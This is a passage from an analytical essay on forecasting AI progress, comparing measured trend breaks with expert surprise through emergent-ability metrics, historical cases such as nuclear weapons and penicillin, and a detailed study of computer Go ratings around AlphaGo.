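| 99% | 95% | 82% | 0.2 |

As accuracy per step climbs steadily from 50 to 80 percent, the score on 20-step tasks stays near zero. It then rises to 82 percent as accuracy per step reaches 99 percent. The average number of errors, calculated from the same answers, falls by two for every ten-point gain in accuracy. A small test makes the break look sharper. A model that solves 0.08 percent of problems will almost certainly score zero on a hundred of them, the same score as a model that can't solve any.

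Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition problems. Gains that looked sudden under exact-match scoring became gradual when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. When they kept exact-match scoring but used many more problems, every model scored better than chance. They also found that over 92 percent of the abilities others had labeled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules. One was exact match, and the other gave a full point on a multiple-choice question if the model's most probable option was correct. With two options, a rise in the correct option's probability from 49 to 51 percent moves the score from 0 to 1 under the second rule.

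Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could disguise steady improvement. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that models were getting better at predicting the right answer at sizes where their scores were still near zero or chance. But they couldn't tell from this at what size the scores would rise. For people who need correct answers, a jump in correct answers is real even if gradual improvement causes it, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong.

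The power formula is only an approximation, and Schaeffer's group acknowledged that token errors aren't independent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a measurement in which only about 9 percent of tokens in ordinary text were "key", and a model's success on tasks depended almost entirely on how well it predicted those. If only 2 tokens in a 20-token answer are difficult, and a model gets each of them right 90 percent of the time, it will get the whole answer right about 81 percent of the time, instead of 12 percent if all 20 were equally difficult. The curve is then much less abrupt than the formula implies.

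Smooth metrics have flaws too. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that counting wrong digits can reward bad answers: if the right answer is 2,345, then 9,345 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticizes the Brier score, which Schaeffer's group had also used. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On four-option questions with evenly spread answers, a model that always gives option A 100 percent scores 1.5 on average. A model that always gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75, half as much, although neither model does better than chance. A smooth metric can therefore show gradual progress before there is any real ability, and so hide a break that a better metric would reveal.

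The strongest evidence that some breaks are more than scoring effects comes from tracking models during training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied small language models of five sizes, with ten training runs per size that differed only in their random starting point. They used a continuous measure, the probability a model gave to the correct next token. On a task that required repeating an earlier sequence, this probability stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. The jump came at different times in different runs, though earlier on average in larger models, and some of the smallest models never made it.

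The researchers also traced the leap to changes in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on. These changes coincided with the leap, and when the researchers copied the later attention patterns into the version saved just before it, that version gained most of the ability.

Random variation between training runs can mislead anyone comparing model sizes. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models trained from different random starts fell into two clusters, one that had learned a task and one that hadn't, even under a continuous measure of error. A researcher who trains one model of each size might see a sudden break between two sizes only because the larger model happened to learn the task and the smaller one didn't. Averaging many runs could instead give a smooth curve that matches hardly any single model's performance.

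Opinion has settled somewhere between the two original positions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. That seems right, but the models in the attention study were small, with at most 410 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than the largest GPT-3, and each task was very narrow. A broad benchmark mixes many skills that a model may acquire at different times, so many small, real jumps could still add up to a smooth total score.

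Abrupt changes can also be predictable. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studied 30 small models trained with identical settings, tracking an internal component that forms before a certain copying ability appears. The time at which the component formed predicted when the ability would appear, typically about 15 percent of the training run in advance. In all 15 further models, the ability appeared within the predicted interval.

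### Correcting the trend for inputs

Wei's graphs and a graph of yearly records have different horizontal axes, and a series can break on one while staying straight on the other. In this invented example, every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to the score:

| Year | Training compute (operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^18 | 20 |
| 2 | 10^19 | 30 |
| 4 | 10^20 | 40 |
| 5 | 10^21 | 50 |
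| 6 | 10^22 | 60 |

The score rises by 5 points a year until year 4, when the rate doubles to 10. All five scores still lie on one line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Developers started increasing compute twice as fast, but each tenfold increase still adds the same number of points. A single large purchase of compute could also produce a jump. If someone had used a thousand times as much compute in year 5 as in year 4, the score would have risen by 30 points that year, as much as in six years at the original rate.

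A result can also fit the trend over time but break the trend adjusted for inputs. Suppose a new method scores 50 in year 6 with 10^20 operations. That score is exactly on the old trend of 5 points a year, so a graph of scores over time would show nothing unusual. But it is a clear break from the input-adjusted trend, because a score of 50 used to take ten times as many operations.

The plain trend is the right one for judging whether a milestone came earlier than past progress implied, since the date is the same whether money or ingenuity was responsible. The adjusted trend is better for judging whether the methods improved. Brundage's Atari forecast, for example, came true only because he counted systems with far more resources than earlier ones. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* includes the similar question of whether Go programs' Elo ratings jumped once they were "adjusted for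 hardware".

Adjusting for inputs can be difficult because there are several and they don't move together. A Go program can use more compute in training, more during each game, or both, and correcting for only one leaves the effect of the other in the result. Outside computing, the input may be hard to measure. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. But the project also used nuclear fission, a newly discovered source of energy, and there is no earlier series from which to estimate what the same money would have achieved with chemical explosives.

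The amount of compute at which a trend bends can also change. Wei and colleagues cautioned that the scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed, since better training data may allow a smaller model to acquire it. A threshold found in one family of models is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much compute the next family will need.

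## How surprise and trend breaks come apart

A milestone can come with both an expert surprise and a measured trend break, with only one of them, or with neither.

| | Trend broke | Trend held |
|---|---|---|
| Experts surprised | High-temperature superconductors, 1986–87 | A steadily improving program beats a champion (invented case, below) |
| Experts not surprised | Nuclear weapons, for the scientists building them | Particle accelerators |

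The case with neither expert surprise nor a trend break gets the least attention. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in any of three measures of particle accelerator performance. Physicists choose a new accelerator's energy years before they switch it on, so few of them are surprised when it reaches that energy.

Expert forecasts and trend extrapolations fail together when both rely on something that stops being true. The record temperature for superconductivity had risen slowly since 1911, and physicists took a 1957 theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducts at about 35 kelvin, and a year later another that does so above 90. Grace thinks the 1986 material was surprising mostly because of the theory. It was 26 years ahead of trend, but the earlier record was too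 uneven for her to count that as a clear break. The 1987 material was 140 years ahead. It may have shocked specialists less than it would have two years earlier, because the 1986 material had already passed the supposed limit, but this is guesswork without physicists' probabilities from the time.

### A steady trend crosses a famous line

A steady trend can surprise forecasters who never look at it. Someone who believes a game requires human intuition has little reason to check a graph of program ratings, and is likely to be surprised when the trend crosses a threshold that everyone watches.

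Suppose a program's Elo rating rises by exactly 100 points a year, from 2000 in year 0, while the best human stays at 2850. If there are no draws, its chances against that player are:

| Year | Program's rating | Wins one game | Wins a best-of-five match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2400 | 7% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 2600 | 19% | 5% |
| 8 | 2800 | 43% | 37% |
| 9 | 2900 | 57% | 63% |
| 10 | 3000 | 70% | 84% |
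| 12 | 3200 | 88% | 99% |

The program overtakes thousands of weaker players on its way to the champion's level, but hardly anyone follows the ratings, and newspapers report only its matches against the champion. It loses these matches through year 8 and wins in year 9. A commentator who had given it a 5 percent chance of winning by then gets 4.3 bits of surprise. But the program gained 100 points in year 9, as it did every year, so it is zero years ahead of trend. In year 4, anyone with the ratings could have worked out that it would pass the champion about halfway between years 8 and 9.

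In the invented case, the threshold is in what people pay attention to, whereas with the first non-stop transatlantic flight it was in the metric, so the data jumped. Chess may be a real example of a threshold in attention. The win that marked the arrival of superhuman chess programs got a lot of press coverage, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, but the programs' ratings had been rising smoothly. Heavy coverage doesn't prove experts had thought the win unlikely, though.

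### Jumps that insiders expected

People can sometimes foresee a jump in one series by watching another. Until 1957, the fastest way to get a weapon across the Atlantic was by plane, and the record in AI Impacts' data was 288 knots. Rockets were improving faster than planes but couldn't yet fly that far. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. Grace calculates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots. Unless planes became much faster first, the first missile to make the crossing would be more than twenty times as fast as they were. The Soviet R-7, tested in August 1957, flew at about 10,000 knots, roughly 500 years ahead of trend. Grace argues that anyone watching rocket speeds could have predicted this jump, though that doesn't show that many people did.

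Nuclear weapons are the best-known trend break. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rates each explosive by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of it. This figure rose from 0.5 for early gunpowder to 1.85 for the best chemical explosive of 1942, a 3.7-fold increase in about 1,140 years. Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb, scored about 4,500, which put it about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier exponential trend. Other reasonable choices of trend give more than 3,000 years.

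There was no such jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, an early nuclear bomb delivered the force of a ton of TNT for about $16,800, excluding development costs, while a ton of TNT had cost about $10,500 in 1920. AI Impacts had too few old prices to fit a trend, and it is unclear whether the bomb was any improvement on this measure.

The physics of nuclear reactions explains the jump in power. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace 2015) points out that nuclear reactions typically involve about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones. A chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material, the critical mass, so Grace thought the first bomb could not have been only slightly better than TNT. A commenter objected that engineers can build small nuclear bombs, such as the American Davy Crockett, which had the force of 10 tons of TNT. That weakens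 her claim about total power, but the Davy Crockett was also light, and its power per kilogram was much closer to that of other nuclear bombs. Someone who knew the physics could therefore expect a jump, even though nothing in a thousand years of data on explosives pointed to one.

Some people did expect nuclear explosives. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and anticipated its use in explosives by 1934. He offered his patent to the British War Office to keep it secret, and the office had accepted it by 1936, according to AI Impacts. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) names only one other physicist who had the idea before the discovery of fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, in December 1938. Within about a week of that news getting out, three more physicists independently saw the possibility. On April 29, 1939,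 the *New York Times* ran an article about large fission explosions, and Germany held a secret meeting on fission the same day.

Physicists still disagreed widely about whether a bomb was practical. Niels Bohr said in 1939 that it would require turning the United States into "one huge factory". That May, Francis Perrin in Paris published an estimate of the critical mass: 44 tons of uranium, or 13 tons with a shell to reflect neutrons back in. In February 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated "something like a pound or two" for a different design, which used fast neutrons and nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form best suited to a bomb.

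By July 1941, a British committee known as MAUD had predicted that 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 3,600 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb, four years later, used 64 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and exploded with the force of about 13,000 tons, so the prediction was within a factor of four. Even if the complete weapon had weighed a ton, the predicted blast would have been 3,600 times that of the same weight of TNT. The committee was in effect forecasting a trend break of several thousand years. Its cost estimate was far less accurate. It expected a plant able to make ten bombs a year to cost $20 million, but the American uranium-235 plants cost over forty times as much.

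Governments took the possibility of a bomb seriously but hesitated to spend heavily on it. Ord reports that the United States spent about $15 million in the three years before it fully committed to the project and $1.8 billion in the three years after. Soviet spies had obtained a summary of the MAUD report in 1941. The Soviet Union still expanded its program again after Hiroshima proved that a bomb was feasible, so the proof was apparently news even to a government that already knew a great deal.

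The bomb was a small surprise to the people who had built it and presumably a huge one to most others. The size of the surprise also depends on the date of the forecast. Grace writes that physicists mostly considered nuclear weapons plausible from about 1939. But Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, also says that a few years before their use, not even physicists generally thought them possible. The two statements are compatible only if "a few years" means at least six.

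### A famous drug and a smooth trend

AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) found no jump of ten or more years' progress in US syphilis deaths between 1916 and 2015, even though penicillin is as famous a breakthrough as the bomb and people generally credit it with the steep fall in syphilis during the 1940s. The largest departure from the trend, in about 1940, was a drop worth five years of progress. Penicillin can't have caused that drop, because in June 1942 there was still only enough American-made penicillin to treat ten patients.

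The older treatment, with arsenic and bismuth, reportedly cured more than 90 percent of the patients who completed it. But it took about a year and could be seriously toxic, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received a full dose. Penicillin's great advantage was that it took only about eight days, so patients could bear to finish the treatment. AI Impacts had no figures for this burden on patients, but doubted that penicillin brought a large jump even there, because Salvarsan, the arsenic drug introduced in 1910, had already been a huge advance on mercury.

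Slow distribution might also have smoothed the death rate, making the drug look less abrupt than it was. And the death rate doesn't show whether doctors were surprised. *Penicillin and syphilis* (Grace, 2015) lists several ways the drug might have been a discontinuity, including saving lives "at a rate nobody thought possible", which is about people's expectations, and producing a step up in life expectancy, which is about a trend. On the evidence about deaths, penicillin belongs in the right-hand column of the table at the start of this section, but there is too little evidence to choose its row.

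Grace had the impression that how big a deal an innovation seems is only loosely related to whether it breaks a trend. She hadn't checked this systematically.

### How often did people see the jump coming?

It would help to know how many historical trend breaks were also surprises. AI Impacts found 88 jumps of ten years or more, but the three columns its researchers set up to record whether people had anticipated each one appear to be empty. The columns were for evidence that people had anticipated the jump, clear reasons why they might have, and the researchers' guess at how many years ahead major governments had anticipated it.

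The existing entries seem to belong to a fourth column, which records whether the researchers, or whoever suggested the case, had expected the jump. Five jumps are marked yes: nuclear weapons, the 1987 superconductor, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the printing press and Eli Whitney's cotton gin. Ten are marked no, and the rest have a question mark or are blank. A yes for the printing press means that someone in the 2010s expected to find a jump in the data, so it isn't evidence of what anyone expected in the fifteenth century.

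Even these entries are subjective. The transatlantic flight is marked "yes" when counted as a jump in passenger speed but with a question mark when counted as a jump in the speed of military payloads, although it was the same flight. The collection therefore can't support any estimate of how often trend breaks surprise experts.

### One notion with two forecasters?

One could argue that surprise and trend breaks are the same thing. A fitted line with a known amount of scatter is a simple statistical forecaster, since it implies a probability for every possible next value. A trend break is then an outcome that had a very low probability under the line. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the chance of a point at least three standard deviations above the line is about 0.13 percent, which corresponds to 9.5 bits of surprise. AI Impacts explains its "robust" label in these terms, saying that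 "one should be less surprised" when a new point misses the line if the earlier data are sparse or irregular.

The arithmetic is correct, and it is useful to have both kinds of error on one scale. But the trend line and the expert forecast are based on different information, so their errors can differ enormously. In the invented game, the line was exactly right and the commentator was badly wrong. With the atomic bomb, the line was wrong by thousands of years, while the MAUD committee was wrong by a factor of four. Calling both errors "surprise" would hide these differences.

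The extrapolation rule is also public and fixed in advance, whereas an expert may weigh factors she couldn't list and change her mind without telling anyone.

A trend can break without surprising forecasters. When the slope of a noisy series rises slightly, each year's result may still be quite probable under the old trend, and the change becomes clear only once there are many points on both sides of it.

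This reply fully works only if someone fixed the rule in advance, which researchers have seldom done. Researchers at AI Impacts chose the shape and starting point of each trend by judgment, long after the events, and for British warships one choice of curve gave eleven jumps while another gave none. The choice of scale can matter just as much. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* contrasts two graphs of recent AI progress. A combined benchmark score rises in a shallow straight line, while the length of tasks that AI systems can complete curves steeply upwards.

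Experts can also let others check their predictions, as Brundage did when he published his Atari forecast along with the trend he had extended. In practice, expert surprise and measured trend breaks differ in how much of the prediction outsiders can verify. The difference is large if the metric, the data, the curve and the threshold for a break were all published before the result. If someone chose them after seeing the finished graph, a claimed trend break deserves about as much suspicion as an expert's memory of having been amazed.

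## Computer Go before and after AlphaGo

Nobody chose a metric, a trend curve and a threshold for a trend break in computer Go before AlphaGo's first win. Anyone studying what people expected and where the trend was heading has to reconstruct both from interviews, blogs, forums and the records of a Go server. The server records are fairly good because programs had played rated public games against people for years.

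### What people expected before 2016

Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to ask experts about the future of computer Go, so the only evidence is scattered remarks. One of the most pessimistic appeared in the *New York Times* in 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Wei's *Notch one more for computers* quotes the newspaper's suggestion that a computer win at Go might be a hundred years away, or more.

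In 2014 *Wired* asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading Go program Crazy Stone, when a machine would win without a handicap. He said maybe ten years, which points to about 2024, and added that he didn't like to make predictions. He gave no probability for an earlier date, so his surprise at an earlier win can't be calculated in bits.

Others expected superhuman Go sooner. Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that it was at most five years away. At about the same time, according to the game-AI developer Alex Champandard, specialists at a gathering in his field generally agreed that Google or another company could speed up progress with a concerted effort. They gave no date, but Google did later build AlphaGo, through its subsidiary DeepMind. Brundage and others had also argued on Twitter that Coulom was too pessimistic.

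The most accurate forecast came from the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita, who in 2011 extrapolated the trend in program strength and concluded that programs would overtake the best humans in four years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, so he was off by about a year. He was also a bit lucky, because progress nearly stopped soon after his forecast and a new method later made up the lost time. Brundage thinks Yamashita would probably have picked a later date if he had repeated the extrapolation in early 2015.

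The nearest things to elicited forecasts are two polls on a Go forum, both started by a player who posts as yoyoma. The first, in *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (2011), asked how long programs would need to rise from 5 dan to 6 dan on the KGS server. Nineteen of 30 voters said less than a year, and it took about nine months. The second, in *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), asked about 7 dan. Twenty-two of 27 voters said less than two years, but it took nearly four, and no one had chosen the option for three to five years. These players had therefore already been surprised by slow progress before AlphaGo came earlier than expected.

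Specialists were also paying attention to neural networks more than a year before the AlphaGo news. In December 2014, *MIT Technology Review* ran a headline, listed on the Chessprogramming wiki, predicting that they would beat the best human players. That same month Martin Müller, a computer Go researcher at the University of Alberta, wrote on his blog, *Martin's Computer Go Adventures*, that networks trained to predict moves were "very promising" for improving existing programs.

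After the win, reporters found experts who were surprised. Francesca Rossi of IBM told Conn (2016), in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, that "we did not expect this to happen so soon", and the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna said many experts hadn't expected it within the next decade. There is no reason to doubt them, but both were speaking after the event. Some well-placed people, including the developer of one of the best Go programs, did think Go was a decade away, but others who knew just as much about AI and games did not.

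### Monte Carlo tree search and the KGS ranks

Amateur Go players start at about 30 kyu and improve to 1 kyu, then move up from 1 dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale. One amateur rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player has on the board at the start. The online Go server KGS ranks programs on the same scale as people, so it is the best source for a trend in program strength.

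Go programs were weak for decades because the method used in chess programs didn't work for Go. A chess program looks ahead through a tree of moves and replies, then scores the positions at the ends with a formula that counts pieces and judges their placement. A chess player has about 40 possible moves in a turn, but a Go player can have more than 250. A scoring formula is also very hard to write for Go, because the value of a stone depends on which groups will survive. According to computer-go.info, faster processors barely helped Go programs between about 2000 and 2006.

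Monte Carlo tree search, which programmers brought to Go around 2006, does without the formula. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, describe it as four steps that a program repeats until it runs out of time:

1. Follow the tree of moves examined so far, mostly choosing moves that have done well but sometimes trying neglected ones.
2. From the end of that path, play random legal moves for both sides until the game is over.
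3. Add the win or loss to the statistics of every position on the path.
4. Add a new position to the tree.

If random games after move A end in a win 73 percent of the time, and those after move B only 54 percent, A looks better. After simulating these games, the program plays the move with the most wins rather than the one with the highest win percentage, because 65,000 wins in 100,000 games are more reliable evidence than 7 in 10. Many processors can share the work, so extra hardware once again made programs stronger.

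Go programs made large gains between 2008 and 2013. In 2008 MoGo, running on a supercomputer, beat an 8-dan professional with a nine-stone handicap, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*. In March 2013 Crazy Stone beat the former Japanese champion Yoshio Ishida with a four-stone handicap. At that rate, programs would have reached even terms with strong professionals some time in 2016. Two games make a very rough trend line, and MoGo's author said in Shotwell's *2010 Super Computer Go* (2010) that nobody had reproduced the program's best handicap results. Even so, the extrapolated date is much earlier than 2025.

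The ranks on KGS rose quickly too, and then stuck:

| Date | Best program's KGS rank | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| About mid-2009 | 1 dan | Monte Carlo tree search |
| August 2010 | 3 dan | Monte Carlo tree search |
| June 2011 | 5 dan | Monte Carlo tree search |
| March 2012 | 6 dan | Monte Carlo tree search |
| January 2016 | 7 dan | The same, plus a neural network |
| June 2016 | 8 dan | The same, plus a neural network |

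All six entries belong to versions of one program, Zen. The ranks for 2011 and 2012 come from fast games, which suit computers. A version of Zen playing slower games took about half a year longer to reach 5 dan. In July 2014, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto wrote that progress had slowed in recent years. They still expected programs to match the top professionals eventually, but didn't guess when.

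A second server, CGOS, where programs play only each other, provides a limited check because it was out of action from 2012 to 2015. In Yamashita (2020), *CGOS max rating graph*, ratings on the full-size board rise slowly from 2006 to 2012 and jump in 2016, when deep learning arrived. The graph would look much the same whether programs improved suddenly in 2016 or steadily during the gap. The KGS record makes a sudden improvement more likely.

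Neural networks produced the last burst of progress before the AlphaGo news. One or two researchers at Facebook built darkforest, whose best version reached a solid 5 dan, two or three ranks above its level of a few months earlier. Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen, reached 7 dan on January 28, 2016, the day after Google announced AlphaGo's win. The forum's members were doubtful at first, because it had played mostly handicap games against weaker opponents, but within three days it had beaten two 7-dan and two 8-dan players. "If only Zen had achieved this 2 days earlier", yoyoma wrote, it would have been the biggest computer Go news in four years.

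AlphaGo played Fan Hui in October 2015, so Zen19X reached its new rank, and darkforest probably made most of its gains, after the match but before the public heard of it. Strictly speaking, these improvements can't belong to the trend that AlphaGo broke, but they show that other teams were getting large gains from neural networks without having seen DeepMind's results.

### What AlphaGo added

AlphaGo kept the tree search and guided it with a policy network and a value network. After training on 30 million moves by strong human players, the policy network predicted the human's move 57 percent of the time. To judge a position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate of who would win with the result of a quick simulated game, which was all that older programs used. The Nature paper by Silver and colleagues reported that even without lookahead, the networks played about as well as the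 best Monte Carlo programs.

AlphaGo on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against other programs. A score that lopsided is a poor measure of the size of the gap, so DeepMind also had AlphaGo give its opponents four handicap stones. It still won 77 percent of games against Crazy Stone, 86 percent against Zen and 99 percent against a weaker program, Pachi. AlphaGo also played five informal games against Fan Hui, with less time per move than in their five formal games, and lost two of the informal ones, which newspapers rarely mentioned.

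The paper also has Elo ratings for AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, counted in ordinary processors (CPUs) and graphics chips (GPUs):

| Player | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1929 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 1 | 2181 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| Fan Hui | – | – | 2908 |
| AlphaGo, many machines (played Fan) | 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |
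| AlphaGo, largest version | 1,920 | 280 | 3168 |

Additional hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating by nearly 1,000 Elo points, from the level of a strong amateur to that of a professional. On a single machine with eight GPUs, it was about as good as Fan, so the match might have been close if DeepMind had used that version. Returns were diminishing by the top of the range, where about 60 percent more hardware added only 28 points.

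### Lee Sedol and the 2017 versions

AlphaGo's win over Fan left open whether it could beat the best players, but Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, told Conn that he couldn't confidently predict that humans would stay ahead for much longer. In a post dated February 28, 2016, Brundage plotted AlphaGo's ratings against its hardware and extended the line to the thinking time it would have in the next match. He projected a rating of about 3500, roughly Lee Sedol's level, without counting any improvement to the program, and gave AlphaGo "a very good chance" of winning.

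*The Concept of ‘Cat Face’* (Taylor, 2016) recounts AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee in March. Lee won the fourth game with a move that the program hadn't predicted.

In May 2017 a newer version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020) dates superhuman play to 2017. A short match can't prove that a program is better than its opponent, but AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind revealed that October, beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. By the Elo formula, if the May version would beat Ke in more than 11 percent of games, AlphaGo Zero would beat him in more than half.

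The pace of improvement after 2015 was as unusual as the first win. By DeepMind's own ratings, AlphaGo went from about 3,140 against Fan to 3,740 against Lee, and AlphaGo Zero reached about 5,190. That is roughly 1,000 points a year, compared with perhaps 160 a year in the KGS record from 2009 to October 2015. Ratings from games between versions of one program tend to exaggerate gains, but even half that rate would be three times the old one. So Go had a slope change as well as a possible jump. The version that beat Lee used 48 of Google's specialized AI chips, while AlphaGo Zero played on a single machine with four, so the gains didn't come from using more chips in each game.

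### How many years ahead of trend was it?

To apply AI Impacts' formula, one needs AlphaGo's rank in October 2015, and there are at least three ways of estimating it.

The first uses AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, which computer-go.info treats as equivalent to 6⅔ dan amateur. AlphaGo won eight of their ten games, including informal ones, which fits a lead of about 240 Elo points. AlphaGo's handicap games against other programs can be used to convert that lead into ranks. In even games, AlphaGo on one machine was rated 961 points above Crazy Stone. When it gave Crazy Stone four stones, it scored 77 percent, which implies a lead of only 210 points, so the stones were worth about 750. Since computer-go.info treats four stones as three and a half ranks, a rank is worth a little over 200 points. The same calculation for Zen gives just under 200. This puts AlphaGo a little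 over one rank above Fan, at about 8 dan.

yoyoma had a simpler method. The copies of Zen and Crazy Stone that DeepMind used were probably about 5 dan, AlphaGo could give them four stones, and so it was arguably 9 dan.

The third estimate assumes the ratings between programs are accurate. The version of AlphaGo that played Fan was rated 1,211 points above Crazy Stone, or about six ranks, which makes it 11 dan. KGS has no such rank, and 11 dan is higher than computer-go.info's figure for the strongest professionals, whom AlphaGo couldn't yet be assumed to beat, so the ratings probably overstate the gap between the two programs.

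The trend can be drawn in several ways too. From August 2010 to March 2012, programs gained 1.9 ranks a year. From mid-2009 to October 2015, plateau included, they gained 0.8. From March 2012 to January 2016 they gained one rank in almost four years, or 0.26 a year. Here is how far ahead of each line AlphaGo was:

| Trend line | AlphaGo at 8 dan | At 9 dan | At 11 dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast years, 2010–12 | 2.5 years behind | 2 years behind | 1 year behind |
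| Long run, 2009–15 | 2.5 years ahead | 4 years ahead | 6 years ahead |
| Slow years, 2012–16 | 4 years ahead | 8 years ahead | 16 years ahead |

Depending on the trend line, AlphaGo arrived anywhere from two and a half years late to sixteen years early. The fast line is a poor choice because that trend had clearly ended by 2015. The slow line isn't much better, because it rests on two points, and the second, Zen19X, reached its rank after AlphaGo's match and with the same kind of method. Without that point, the recent rate is zero, and the trend would never have reached AlphaGo's level. The long-run line seems the least bad of the three. Data from computer-go.info, which cover a longer period, give a roughly similar result. They put the leading program of 1997 at about 6 kyu, which implies a gain of 0.6 ranks a year up to 2015 and makes a 9-dan AlphaGo five years early.

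Measured against the long-run trend, AlphaGo was less than ten years of progress ahead, the minimum AI Impacts requires for even a moderate jump. The earlier data are also so uneven that it would be hard to call any jump robust.

Correcting for hardware shrinks the lead further, but the amount depends on which program's hardware one adjusts. Reduced to a single GPU, AlphaGo was only about 250 points above Crazy Stone, a bit more than one rank. If Crazy Stone was 5 or 6 dan in those tests, AlphaGo was 6 or 7 dan, or zero to one and a half years ahead of the long-run line.

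The other option is to give the older programs more computing power. A member of the Go forum guessed that ten times the computing power might add a stone or two to a Monte Carlo program's strength. AlphaGo had nearly forty times as many CPUs as Crazy Stone, which by that guess would add about two and a half stones. Subtracting that many ranks from the 9-dan and 11-dan estimates leaves AlphaGo between half a year and three years ahead. This doesn't account for AlphaGo's GPUs, which Crazy Stone didn't use.

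### Yudkowsky's reading and Brundage's

On January 27, 2016, the day of the announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky posted on Facebook that AlphaGo, unlike Deep Blue or robotic cars, was a real sign that very powerful AI might arrive soon. "As the authors observe," he wrote, the result was "at least one decade faster than trend".

The decade in the Nature paper referred to what people had expected, but Yudkowsky repeated it as a statement about data. On the KGS ranks, AlphaGo was ten or more years ahead of the trend only if one combines the slowest trend line with the highest estimate of AlphaGo's strength.

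His view of what kind of advance it was has better support. He said he had earlier named sharply above-trend Go play by a neural algorithm as a warning sign, but only in private conversation, so others can't check the wording. He also thought the result showed that general-purpose learning was starting to handle problems that people solve by intuition, and that a new algorithm could bring a sudden gain in competence. The ratings support a weaker version of this. Neural networks ended a plateau of nearly four years, for Zen and darkforest as well as AlphaGo, and improvement afterwards was much faster than before. But a patchy record from one game is weak evidence about how easy human intelligence is to reproduce.

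Brundage, writing a month later, thought AlphaGo was "perhaps" a few years ahead of schedule on reported performance, but that it was unclear whether it was ahead at all after allowing for hardware, data and effort. The first judgment holds up well, since the long-run trend line puts AlphaGo two and a half to six years ahead. He was also right that comparing Crazy Stone with the largest version of AlphaGo mixes two very different budgets.

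The hardware argument has weaknesses, though. The biggest version of darkforest used 64 GPUs, eight times as many as AlphaGo on one machine, and was still only 5 dan. It had far fewer CPUs, so the comparison isn't clean, but chips alone clearly didn't make a program strong. MoGo had 800 processor cores in 2010 and still needed a handicap of six or seven stones against professionals. Part of DeepMind's achievement was a program that played much better with more hardware, and running AlphaGo on one GPU removes that advantage from the comparison. The 2017 versions, which Brundage couldn't have known about, were far stronger and used fewer chips, which also counts against the idea that AlphaGo succeeded mostly because of spending on match-day hardware.

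Data and effort are harder to correct for. AlphaGo learned from a large collection of human games played on KGS, and in early 2016 nobody knew how much it depended on them. AlphaGo Zero later learned without human games, but that doesn't show how strong the 2015 version would have been without them. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while other Go programs typically had a handful at most. We have no series of team sizes and results, so we can't estimate what 20 people should have achieved by October 2015. The game developers who said a big company could speed up progress had the right idea, but they didn't say by how much.

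## Chess, image recognition, speech, translation and protein structure

Chess has a much fuller record than Go. The Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings go back to 1984 and come from thousands of games that programs played against each other on standard computers at tournament speed. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, famously predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

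### Chess

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, so Simon's date was about thirty years too early. Simon gave no probability, but if he was 90 percent sure, the lack of a computer champion by the end of 1967 was a surprise of 3.3 bits. Simon was making a prediction about his own field, since he and his collaborator Allen Newell worked on chess programs. AI Impacts counted 20 mentions of chess in the pair's 1975 Turing Award lecture.

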